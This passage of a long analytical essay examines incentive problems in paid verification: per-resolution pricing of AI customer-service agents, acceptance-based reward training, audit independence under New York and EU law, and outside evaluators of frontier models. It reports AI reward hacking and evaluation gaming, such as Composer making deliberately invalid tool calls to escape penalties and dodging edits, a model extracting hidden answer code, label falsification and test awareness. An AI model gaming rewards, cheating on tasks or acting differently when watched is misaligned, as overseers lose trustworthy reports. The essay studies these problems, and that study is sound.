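When silence counts as a resolution, the shop pays $148.50 for 150 failures, which raises its cost per solved problem to about $1.24. Its managers see a success rate of 75% and may cut staff because of it. But ignoring silence is unfair to the seller, which would earn nothing for 300 good answers and would have to charge $1.98 per confirmed resolution to make the same $594. The AI check gets close to the true total partly because the 30 solved problems it misses offset some of the 60 abandoned ones it charges for.

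Intercom's refund rule would correct some of these errors. If 30 of the 150 customers came back to the same conversation for help, the bill would fall by $29.70. The rule doesn't mention customers who phone or start a new conversation instead, so the shop might pay for both the chatbot's failure and the staff member who fixes it.

### How many resolutions are false?

No one seems to have independently measured how often the resolutions that vendors bill for their AI agents leave the problem unsolved. Aissist, which sells customer-service agents itself, says it knows of no independent audit or study across several vendors that measures real resolution rates.

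The available figures are only hints. In May 2024, a customer commenting on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* complained that about 60% of its "automated resolutions" were people who had simply left the conversation. Some of them had presumably found their answer, and Zendesk has since changed its rules. In a survey by the research firm NewtonX and the vendor Ada, just 24% of 2,000 consumers said AI alone had resolved their issue, according to NewtonX's *Most AI customer service deployments have a resolution problem* (2026). That is far below the rates vendors usually advertise, but the survey did not match consumers' answers to what vendors had billed. It also found that 55% of the businesses running AI agents combined the results for AI and human staff, which would make false resolutions hard to notice.

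Research on human agents shows how ambiguous silence can be. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) examines customers who typed a question while waiting in a queue and wrote nothing more once an agent replied. At 17 companies, these customers accounted for an average of 22% of conversations, ranging from 3% to 70%. The researchers classified the text of conversations at an American telecommunications company and estimated that 51.8% of its silent customers had already left the queue, while the rest had received help without acknowledging it. As far as the researchers know, companies count both groups as served.

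That split can't be applied directly to chatbots, because the customers in the study left when they tired of waiting for a person. A chatbot answers at once, but the customer may leave because the answer is useless. Still, it would be surprising if nearly all silent customers were satisfied.

A business could measure this by contacting a random sample of its silent customers a few days later. If 400 replied and 20% still had the problem, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. People who gave up on the chatbot may be less willing to answer a survey, which is a bigger difficulty than the margin of error.

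### Acceptance as a training signal

An AI agent doesn't receive the $0.99, so the fee can influence its answers only through the people who build and configure it. Telling a model about rewards may do little. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) found that adding persuasive wording about incentives to the prompt had no detectable effect on how many tasks two models completed in 240 runs. Training a model on whether its answers are accepted is a more direct way to influence them.

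Cursor, which makes a programming editor, trained its code suggestions this way in 2025. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains that the company releases a version of the model, records which suggestions users accept, adjusts the model towards the choices that earned higher rewards, and repeats this with the new version. Each round of release and data collection took up to two hours.

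To illustrate the method, they assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so showing it pays only when p is above 25%. With a reward of a for acceptance and a penalty of b for rejection, the cut-off is b/(a + b), which works much like an evaluator's flagging threshold. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, because it also takes account of the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

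The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones. For example, if users had previously accepted 30% of suggestions, they would have rejected about 490 suggestions for every 700 they rejected before. The company did not report whether the accepted code was better.

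Without a penalty, the cut-off would be zero and the model would do best by showing every suggestion. Fin's pricing has no such penalty. Intercom earns $0.99 if the customer accepts an answer and nothing if the customer rejects it or Fin passes the query to staff. Leaving aside computing costs and the risk of losing the client, even an answer with a 5% chance of acceptance is worth more to Intercom than passing the query to staff. If Intercom had to pay $0.33 for every rejected answer, an answer would be worth giving only if its chance of acceptance were above 25%, as in Cursor's example.

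By default, Fin passes frustrated customers to staff without charge, so Intercom does not fully exploit this incentive. Intercom also now charges for handovers that the client has built into a procedure, and describes this as a way to let clients involve staff where compliance rules require it. The charge raises clients' bills, but Intercom earns as much from a planned handover as from an answer, so it has no financial reason to avoid one.

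### Why accepted is not the same as correct

A programmer who presses Tab has quickly judged that a suggestion looks useful, but the code may contain an error that surfaces months after the model has received its reward. Suppose 60% of users would accept a suggestion that looks familiar but has a subtle bug, while only 20% would accept one that is correct but unusual. Under Cursor's illustrative reward, showing the buggy suggestion earns 0.35 on average and showing the correct one loses 0.05. A model trained only on this reward would learn to show the buggy suggestion and withhold the correct one.

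How silence is counted also matters in training, where it usually counts as rejection, the opposite of Intercom's default. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open reproduction of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who studies a good suggestion for longer than that and then types it by hand would teach the model not to make it. Code completion therefore tends to undercount good outputs, while customer service tends to overcount them.

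Cursor later tried to measure more closely what users want. For Composer, a model for longer programming tasks, it tracked whether edits stayed in the code and whether users sent dissatisfied messages afterwards. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the share of edits that stayed rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. These are better signals than a key press, but an edit can also stay in the code because nobody has noticed an error in it.

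Composer also learned to avoid being judged. Cursor initially discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer began to make invalid requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward.

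Fin's pricing has the opposite effect. Intercom charges nothing if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer leaves, but it charges $0.99 if Fin guesses and the customer doesn't reply. Both rules distort the choice between asking and answering, which should depend on how ambiguous the request is.

The Composer researchers argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the outputs, because they are trying to get something done. This seems right for failures users can see. A programmer will soon notice if an assistant stops editing files, but may not notice a security flaw in code that runs.

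### When paying for results works

The case for outcome-based pricing is that the seller bears the cost of visible failure. Other pricing models have their own distortions. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that charging for each unit of text can reward wordy answers, and that a flat subscription can tempt the seller to save money by using a weaker model. Rike and Buchanan write that when Intercom set its price at $0.99, it expected each resolution to cost it $1.21. It therefore stood to lose 22 cents per resolution until it made Fin cheaper to run.

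The seller has much less reason to fix invisible failures. In the earlier example, Intercom would earn another $99 if Fin learned to solve 100 of the 250 queries that went to staff. If Fin instead learned to solve 100 of the 150 queries that customers silently abandoned, Intercom would earn nothing extra, because it was already charging for them.

The pricing therefore works best when both sides can tell whether the agent has done the job. The analysts in 葉's report recommend it for frequent, repetitive requests such as password resets and order status. A shop can check its records to see whether a customer logged in after a reset. But a customer who gets wrong tax advice may not find out for a year, long after a 72-hour window has closed.

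The client must also want to know about failures. If a customer gives up on a $40 refund that the shop owes, the shop keeps the $40 and pays Intercom $0.99. A shop that depends on loyal customers would still want to know, but others might prefer not to. Sierra counts a prevented cancellation as an outcome it can charge for. Its pricing may well align its incentives with its client's, as it argues, but the customer who wanted to cancel is not a party to the contract.

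Finally, checking outputs costs money. *Teaming Up with AI* notes that more accurate evaluation allows better incentives but costs the user more. It also notes that in a market with few sellers, only large buyers may be able to negotiate their own terms. If a resolution costs $0.99, paying staff to spend three minutes reviewing each conversation would probably cost more than the resolution. Checking a random sample is much cheaper, but it lowers the client's bill only if the contract lets the client reclaim money for the failures found.

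## Audits of AI systems required by law

The most direct remedy for acceptance pay is to ban it. In the United States, independence rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revised in 2000 bar an accounting firm, with limited exceptions, from earning a contingent fee for any service to a company it audits. The ban covers services other than the audit because an auditor paid a share of a client's tax savings would have reason to accept the tax scheme when it checked the accounts. Accounting Today's *SEC Slams 'Contingent Fee' Loophole* (2004) explains that such fees create "a mutuality of interest" between auditor and client. Some accounting firms argued that the rules allowed contingent fees for tax work, but the SEC's chief accountant rejected that reading.

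Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit checks their compliance with the Act, including its rules on the algorithms that recommend content. Auditors may not work for "fees which are contingent on the result of the audit", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Article 37 has applied to the first group of platforms since August 2023.

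The EU's AI Act has no matching ban for notified bodies, the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems. Article 31, which has applied since August 2025, requires them to be independent of the developer and forbids consulting that would conflict with their independence. It doesn't mention fees that depend on the result. The omission is odd, because the EU's 2008 template for product-safety laws bars certification bodies from tying their managers' and assessors' pay to the results of assessments. A contingent fee would still be hard to reconcile with the AI Act's general duty of impartiality.

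The EU's AI Act makes it harder for developers to shop for a lenient verdict. A developer can choose its outside assessor, called a notified body, but must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another. Notified bodies must also tell each other about approvals they have refused. However, developers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, can assess their own systems.

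### What a ban leaves in place

A ban on contingent fees stops auditors from earning more for a pass, but it doesn't remove their fear of losing the client. In the earlier threshold example, a fixed fee removed only about half of the combined effect of these two pressures.

Under the DSA, the platform still chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year. The platform is also responsible for verifying the auditor's capabilities and independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. Article 37 bars an auditor from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and from selling it other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. But a firm in its first year could still get nine more audits from the platform, and a much shorter limit in Gujarat did not keep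 auditors honest.

Platforms may also need audits under separate codes of conduct on subjects such as hate speech and disinformation (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten of KPMG, 2026). An audit firm that also hopes to win that work has more to lose by annoying the client. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) raises concerns about auditors' diverse portfolios and tight timelines. However, a firm with a large portfolio also has more to lose from a scandal.

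The law gives auditors some bargaining power by requiring platforms to provide access to relevant data and premises. A developer that volunteers a frontier model for outside evaluation can refuse such access.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required outside audits of some AI hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

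The employer hires the auditor, although a vendor may also commission an audit to help sell its product. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that the auditor must be an expert with no financial interest in the employer and nothing to gain from a particular result. A fee due only for a favourable result would presumably break that rule.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Suppose it advances 60 of 200 men and 21 of 100 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and dividing the women's rate by the men's gives the women an impact ratio of 0.70. If the tool produces scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't require tests for bias by age or disability, and auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

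Federal guidelines treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.70 as long as it publishes the figure. Auditors therefore cannot sell a formal passing result, but employers still want ratios above 0.8 because a rejected applicant could use a lower one in a lawsuit.

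Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that gives a tool's score 60% of the weight needs an audit, but one that gives the same tool's score 40% and an interview 60% does not. Some interviewees in *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) blamed lobbying by AI vendors and large employers for this narrow definition.

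### Few audits, for unknown reasons

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search for audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City. The employers sampled were mainly ones that hired Cornell University graduates, so they may not represent employers of less-educated workers.

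The 373 employers with missing reports did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have given its score too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have had an audit that the students couldn't find. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, where outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, which may count as a success for the law even though it produced no audit.

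A missing report also doesn't show whether auditors are biased, because an employer that never hired an auditor can't have put pressure on one. If the law required an audit, the employer is at fault for not getting one, and so is the city for not enforcing the law.

### Audits that clients keep to themselves

Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that employers had paid them to audit tools covered by the law but then declined to publish the results. Another employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not answer when Wright and colleagues asked.

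Withholding a bad audit result could make financial sense for an employer. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, but if the chance of paying it is one in 100, the expected cost is about $5,500. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. The discrimination in that case was much plainer than anything a low impact ratio shows. Still, if publishing a bad audit raised the chance of a similar settlement by two percentage points, it would cost the employer $7,300 on average, more than the expected fine.

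Employers' choices about which reports to publish can make published audits look too favourable, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose auditors test 100 tools and find at least one ratio below 0.8 for 40 of them. If employers publish all 60 favourable reports and only four of the others, about 6% of the published reports will contain a low ratio. This resembles rating shopping, except that the client needs only one auditor because it can withhold an unfavourable report.

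Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would break the four-fifths rule. The difference suggests that employers were withholding bad results, but errors in the audits or mistaken impressions among the auditors could also explain it.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a later and larger collection of 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This conflicts less with Wright and colleagues' result than it appears to, because they counted ratios rather than audits. Their 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of the reports would contain at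 least one such ratio.

Auditors paid by employers do report unfavourable figures, and some employers publish them. But a low impact ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a tool is biased. Even if a tool selects 30% of applicants from every group in the long run, a group of 50 applicants will by chance have a selection rate below 24%, and so an impact ratio below 0.8, about 14% of the time.

### Room for a favourable answer

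Calculating an impact ratio requires only division, so it should leave an auditor less room for bias than judging whether a chatbot's advice is dangerous. Most of the discretion comes earlier, in choosing the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows from a client's data that would give "stellar results", but said they would never do this themselves.

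Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked under or knew the law. Several described difficulty getting data from vendors, who were not subject to the law and worried about revealing trade secrets. The clients' own records could also be poor. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women because half of the US population is.

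Some clients supplied little data at first and gave full access only after the initial results indicated a problem. Although more data should make each result more accurate, the final figures will be too favourable on average if clients request a recheck only when the first result is bad, because nobody rechecks the results that were good by luck.

The interviewees also disagreed about what independence required. Two thought that being paid for an audit might compromise the auditor's independence. Others wanted more freedom to work closely with clients, and one argued that helping a client manage its data made a better audit possible. Two interviewees found advice and preparation for audits more lucrative than auditing. Both thought an auditor shouldn't give advice, so they didn't call themselves auditors. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor.

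Gerchick and colleagues found that some choices in the published reports could conceal bias. The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports did so. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats real people. Employers may also share an audit that pools data from several users of a tool, so a report can contain little or no data from the employer that publishes it.

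Missing data could matter more. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

One auditor's reports stated whether each tool had "passed" certain standards. Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which this auditor had failed a tool, although some of its audits lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. This could mean that the auditor catered to its clients, but the same pattern would appear if it had failed several tools and the clients had not published those reports.

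Of 25 reports from 2023, 13 were followed by another in 2024, almost always from the same auditor. Clients may have stayed because they were happy with the work or because changing auditors is inconvenient. To detect pressure on auditors, researchers would need to know whether clients were more likely to leave after an unfavourable audit, as New York's drivers were after a failed emissions test. Withheld reports make that comparison difficult.

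### Checking the city's checks

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the State Comptroller published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells the audits the law requires and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

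The department reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one case of non-compliance. To check the department's work, the Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. This suggests that the department was missing most of what a closer review would have flagged. According to DLA Piper, the department also had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

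The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. A report posted in the wrong place on a website is the employer's mistake, so the total doesn't measure how many auditors were biased. The Comptroller checked compliance with the law but didn't retest the tools, so the review doesn't show how many of the published ratios were wrong.

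The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gave a score, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most violations.

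Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department under Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, with more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. A higher chance of a fine would give employers more reason to commission and publish audits, but would do less to make the audits honest unless the department also checked the auditors' data.

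### Negative findings under the Digital Services Act

The DSA removes some of the choices that employers have in New York. The European Commission designates the platforms that must have an audit, so a platform can't decide that the law doesn't apply to it. Platforms must also send the audit report to the Commission, so they can't hide an unfavourable report from the regulator as New York employers can. They must publish the report too, although they may remove confidential information from the public version.

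The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the auditor to reach a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative for each obligation. Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and some contained negative conclusions. The hope of repeat business therefore does not always stop auditors from reporting the failures of a client that chose and paid them.

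Readers of an audit report can't easily tell how many failures the auditor passed. Suppose two auditors each check 50 obligations and reach five negative conclusions, all correct. If the first auditor's client broke five obligations and the second's broke 20, the two reports would look equally strict, even though the first auditor caught every failure and the second passed 15.

The share of platforms with at least one negative conclusion is even less informative. If each platform had 50 obligations and only a 2% chance of a negative conclusion on each, 64% of platforms would receive at least one. An auditor could also flag clear but minor breaches, such as a missing item in a public report, while judging leniently whether a platform has done enough to protect children. Assessing child protection requires much more judgement, which leaves more room for bias.

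Auditors may also risk relatively little by flagging failures under the DSA. A negative conclusion doesn't itself bring a fine. The platform has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. If the client can fix the problem cheaply, it has little reason to punish the auditor. The Commission can also conduct its own investigation of the platform, so an auditor that overlooks an obvious breach risks embarrassment.

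Researchers could use the Commission's investigations as back-checks by comparing its findings with the auditors' conclusions on the same obligations over the same period. The Commission probably investigates platforms it already suspects, so this comparison would exaggerate how often auditors miss failures in general. It could still show whether the auditors' mistakes mostly favour the client. Researchers could also use the published reports to test whether an audit firm is more lenient towards platforms that buy more of its other services, as Baghai and Becker did with Indian rating agencies. For this, they would need the platforms to disclose what they pay the firm.

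## Outside evaluators of frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, largely decide which outsiders may examine the models before release. In September 2026, the leaders of several developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with access like an employee's (Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Sam Altman of OpenAI made his promise after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

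In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with METR and three others: Transluce, a non-profit that studies how models behave; Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside a model as it runs.

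### Who pays the evaluators

Donors provide most of METR's income. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the frontier developers, but it accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it is also working unpaid on its six-week pilot at OpenAI, while OpenAI covers the computing and supplies devices and office space.

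Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge, and says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks clients for a fair market fee. It won't accept pay that depends on the outcome, or separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Apollo may therefore be earning a fee for the current pilot, but its terms are unclear.

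Goodfire's pay is also unclear, and it has commercial ties to two developers. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

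| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | What the developer supplies | Who picks the staff | Who can redact | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Employee-like access for six people | Unclear | Anthropic, narrowly | METR, without a veto |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | Versions and records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Unclear | OpenAI, for confidential information | METR |
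| Transluce at OpenAI | Not OpenAI | Selected models and tests, computing, devices, workspace | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information | Transluce, except results on internal-only models |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear; Apollo normally charges | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, tools, computing | Unclear | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Apollo, with limits on what employees tell it |
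| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Access to the insides of models | Unclear | OpenAI, for confidential information | Goodfire |

Donors can have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that many evaluators belong to a network of organisations that grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, and that much of this funding was aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. Donors might prefer alarming findings if they fear a catastrophe, or reassuring ones if they own shares in AI companies, so the direction of any bias is harder to predict than when the developer pays.

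### Dependence without a fee

An evaluator that refuses fees still needs permission from the developer to test its next model. Fear of losing that access raises the evaluator's threshold for flagging problems, just as fear of losing a contract would. If METR lost access, it could also lose some of its donations, since donors presumably support it partly because it can study models that other outsiders can't.

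Transluce's pilot was due to start in early December and last six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing up its findings while negotiating for that access, and could feel some pressure even if OpenAI makes no threats. But OpenAI has publicly promised outside scrutiny, and dropping an assessor soon after a critical report would look bad.

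Apollo also has one dominant source of work. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 18 pre-release assessments, 13 of which concern OpenAI's models. These counts don't measure revenue, but Apollo would lose much of its access to unreleased models if OpenAI stopped cooperating.

Apollo's history with Anthropic is more mixed. In May 2025, Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Anthropic still let Apollo test Claude Sonnet 4.5 four months later, and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo then declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6, and its list of work includes no later Claude model. Either side may have ended the arrangement, or Apollo may have done work it hasn't listed. Outsiders would see much the same gap if a developer stopped inviting an evaluator because of an awkward verdict.

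### Reporting refusals and redactions

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything from their work. The excerpts also classed the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its report. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions because of the review (METR 2026). But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

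The November 2026 terms give evaluators more protection. Apollo says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will report what access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined and how much the refusals mattered.

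Suppose an assessor asks OpenAI for the records of 1,000 test conversations and receives 100, none of which shows deception. If the assessor has no right to report the refusal, it might be able to publish only that it found no deception in the records it examined. A right to report the refusal lets readers learn that OpenAI withheld the other 900, so OpenAI has to consider how refusing will look.

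The right helps readers less when a developer redacts evidence. If an assessor concludes that OpenAI's monitoring misses half of a model's deceptive actions, and OpenAI removes the transcripts as confidential, readers can't check the claim and OpenAI can dispute it more easily. The right also doesn't protect future access. An assessor could announce that OpenAI had not renewed its pilot, but OpenAI could cite cost or a change of priorities, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was true.

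Under the agreement, Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive those results, along with the rest of the unredacted findings. The committee has some authority, but it is still part of the organisation being assessed. The restriction matters because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release, as Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

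Similarly, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule guards against publishing gossip, but it also gives OpenAI a say in whether Apollo can publish facts that OpenAI's staff thought an assessor should know.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles under which developers may also get time to fix a problem before an assessor reveals it. The delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but for a finding about how a company manages its staff or training, it would protect the company more than the public.

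### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Evaluators complete a checklist and publish it with their findings. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as shareholdings, and state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR and Transluce use the standard, and SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, has expanded on it in its own principles.

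*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the word "simultaneously" in the checklist leaves a large gap. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. When METR assessed Anthropic before its stock-market listing, one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist answer was still no.

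Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR evidently told readers about the job talks even though the checklist didn't require it. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't make the evaluator less biased. The forensic experts described earlier took on their supposed client's view without noticing. Even an organisation that turns down every fee can't stop its staff from wanting to work for the companies they examine, where the pay may be much higher.

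AEF-1 calls for disclosure of a competitor's money but doesn't expressly forbid it, so Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would not disqualify Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, it could gain from a harsh verdict on its rival, but any hope of selling Goodfire to OpenAI would be a reason to prefer a lenient one. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire or that either interest has affected its work.

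*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by over 100 people, calls for evaluators inside AI companies to refuse any reward that depends on their findings and to have no other significant business with those companies. It also says developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. The letter mentions protection from lawsuits and funding that would continue after a bad report, but offers no mechanism to guarantee access to the next model.

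### Critics of OpenAI's pilot

The letter also asks for the same access that a company's own highly privileged employees have. Transluce states that its pilot does not provide this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

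That last rule could matter more than the size of the assessors' offices or computing budgets. An employee who knows about a hidden problem may be willing to mention it privately but not if a manager will be told. Relatedly, Von Arx said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and ask OpenAI to confirm things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI has ordinary reasons for caution, since METR's staff are also working inside Anthropic and a leak could help a competitor.

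Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised. The evaluators have compromised too. Apollo argued on 29 September that meaningful outside testing required access equivalent to an employee's, and announced seven weeks later that it had accepted less. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the Forum's letter. The evaluators may well have made the right choice, because a limited pilot can uncover more than no pilot. But if a developer knows that evaluators will accept limited access, it has little reason to offer more.

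### When evaluators disagreed with developers

Several published assessments contain findings that a developer probably would not have wanted. METR reported catching GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the length of software task that Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

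METR still agreed with OpenAI's main conclusion that Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse problems. METR explained this reasoning, which a sceptic might see as generous to OpenAI, and added that it could become more worried if future models showed less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it.

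Apollo Research came closer to openly disagreeing with OpenAI over GPT-6 Astra. In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol, which OpenAI could have cited as evidence of a large improvement in safety. However, Astra's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, and Apollo had only three days with the model. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. An evaluator trying to please its client could have published the two percentages without that warning.

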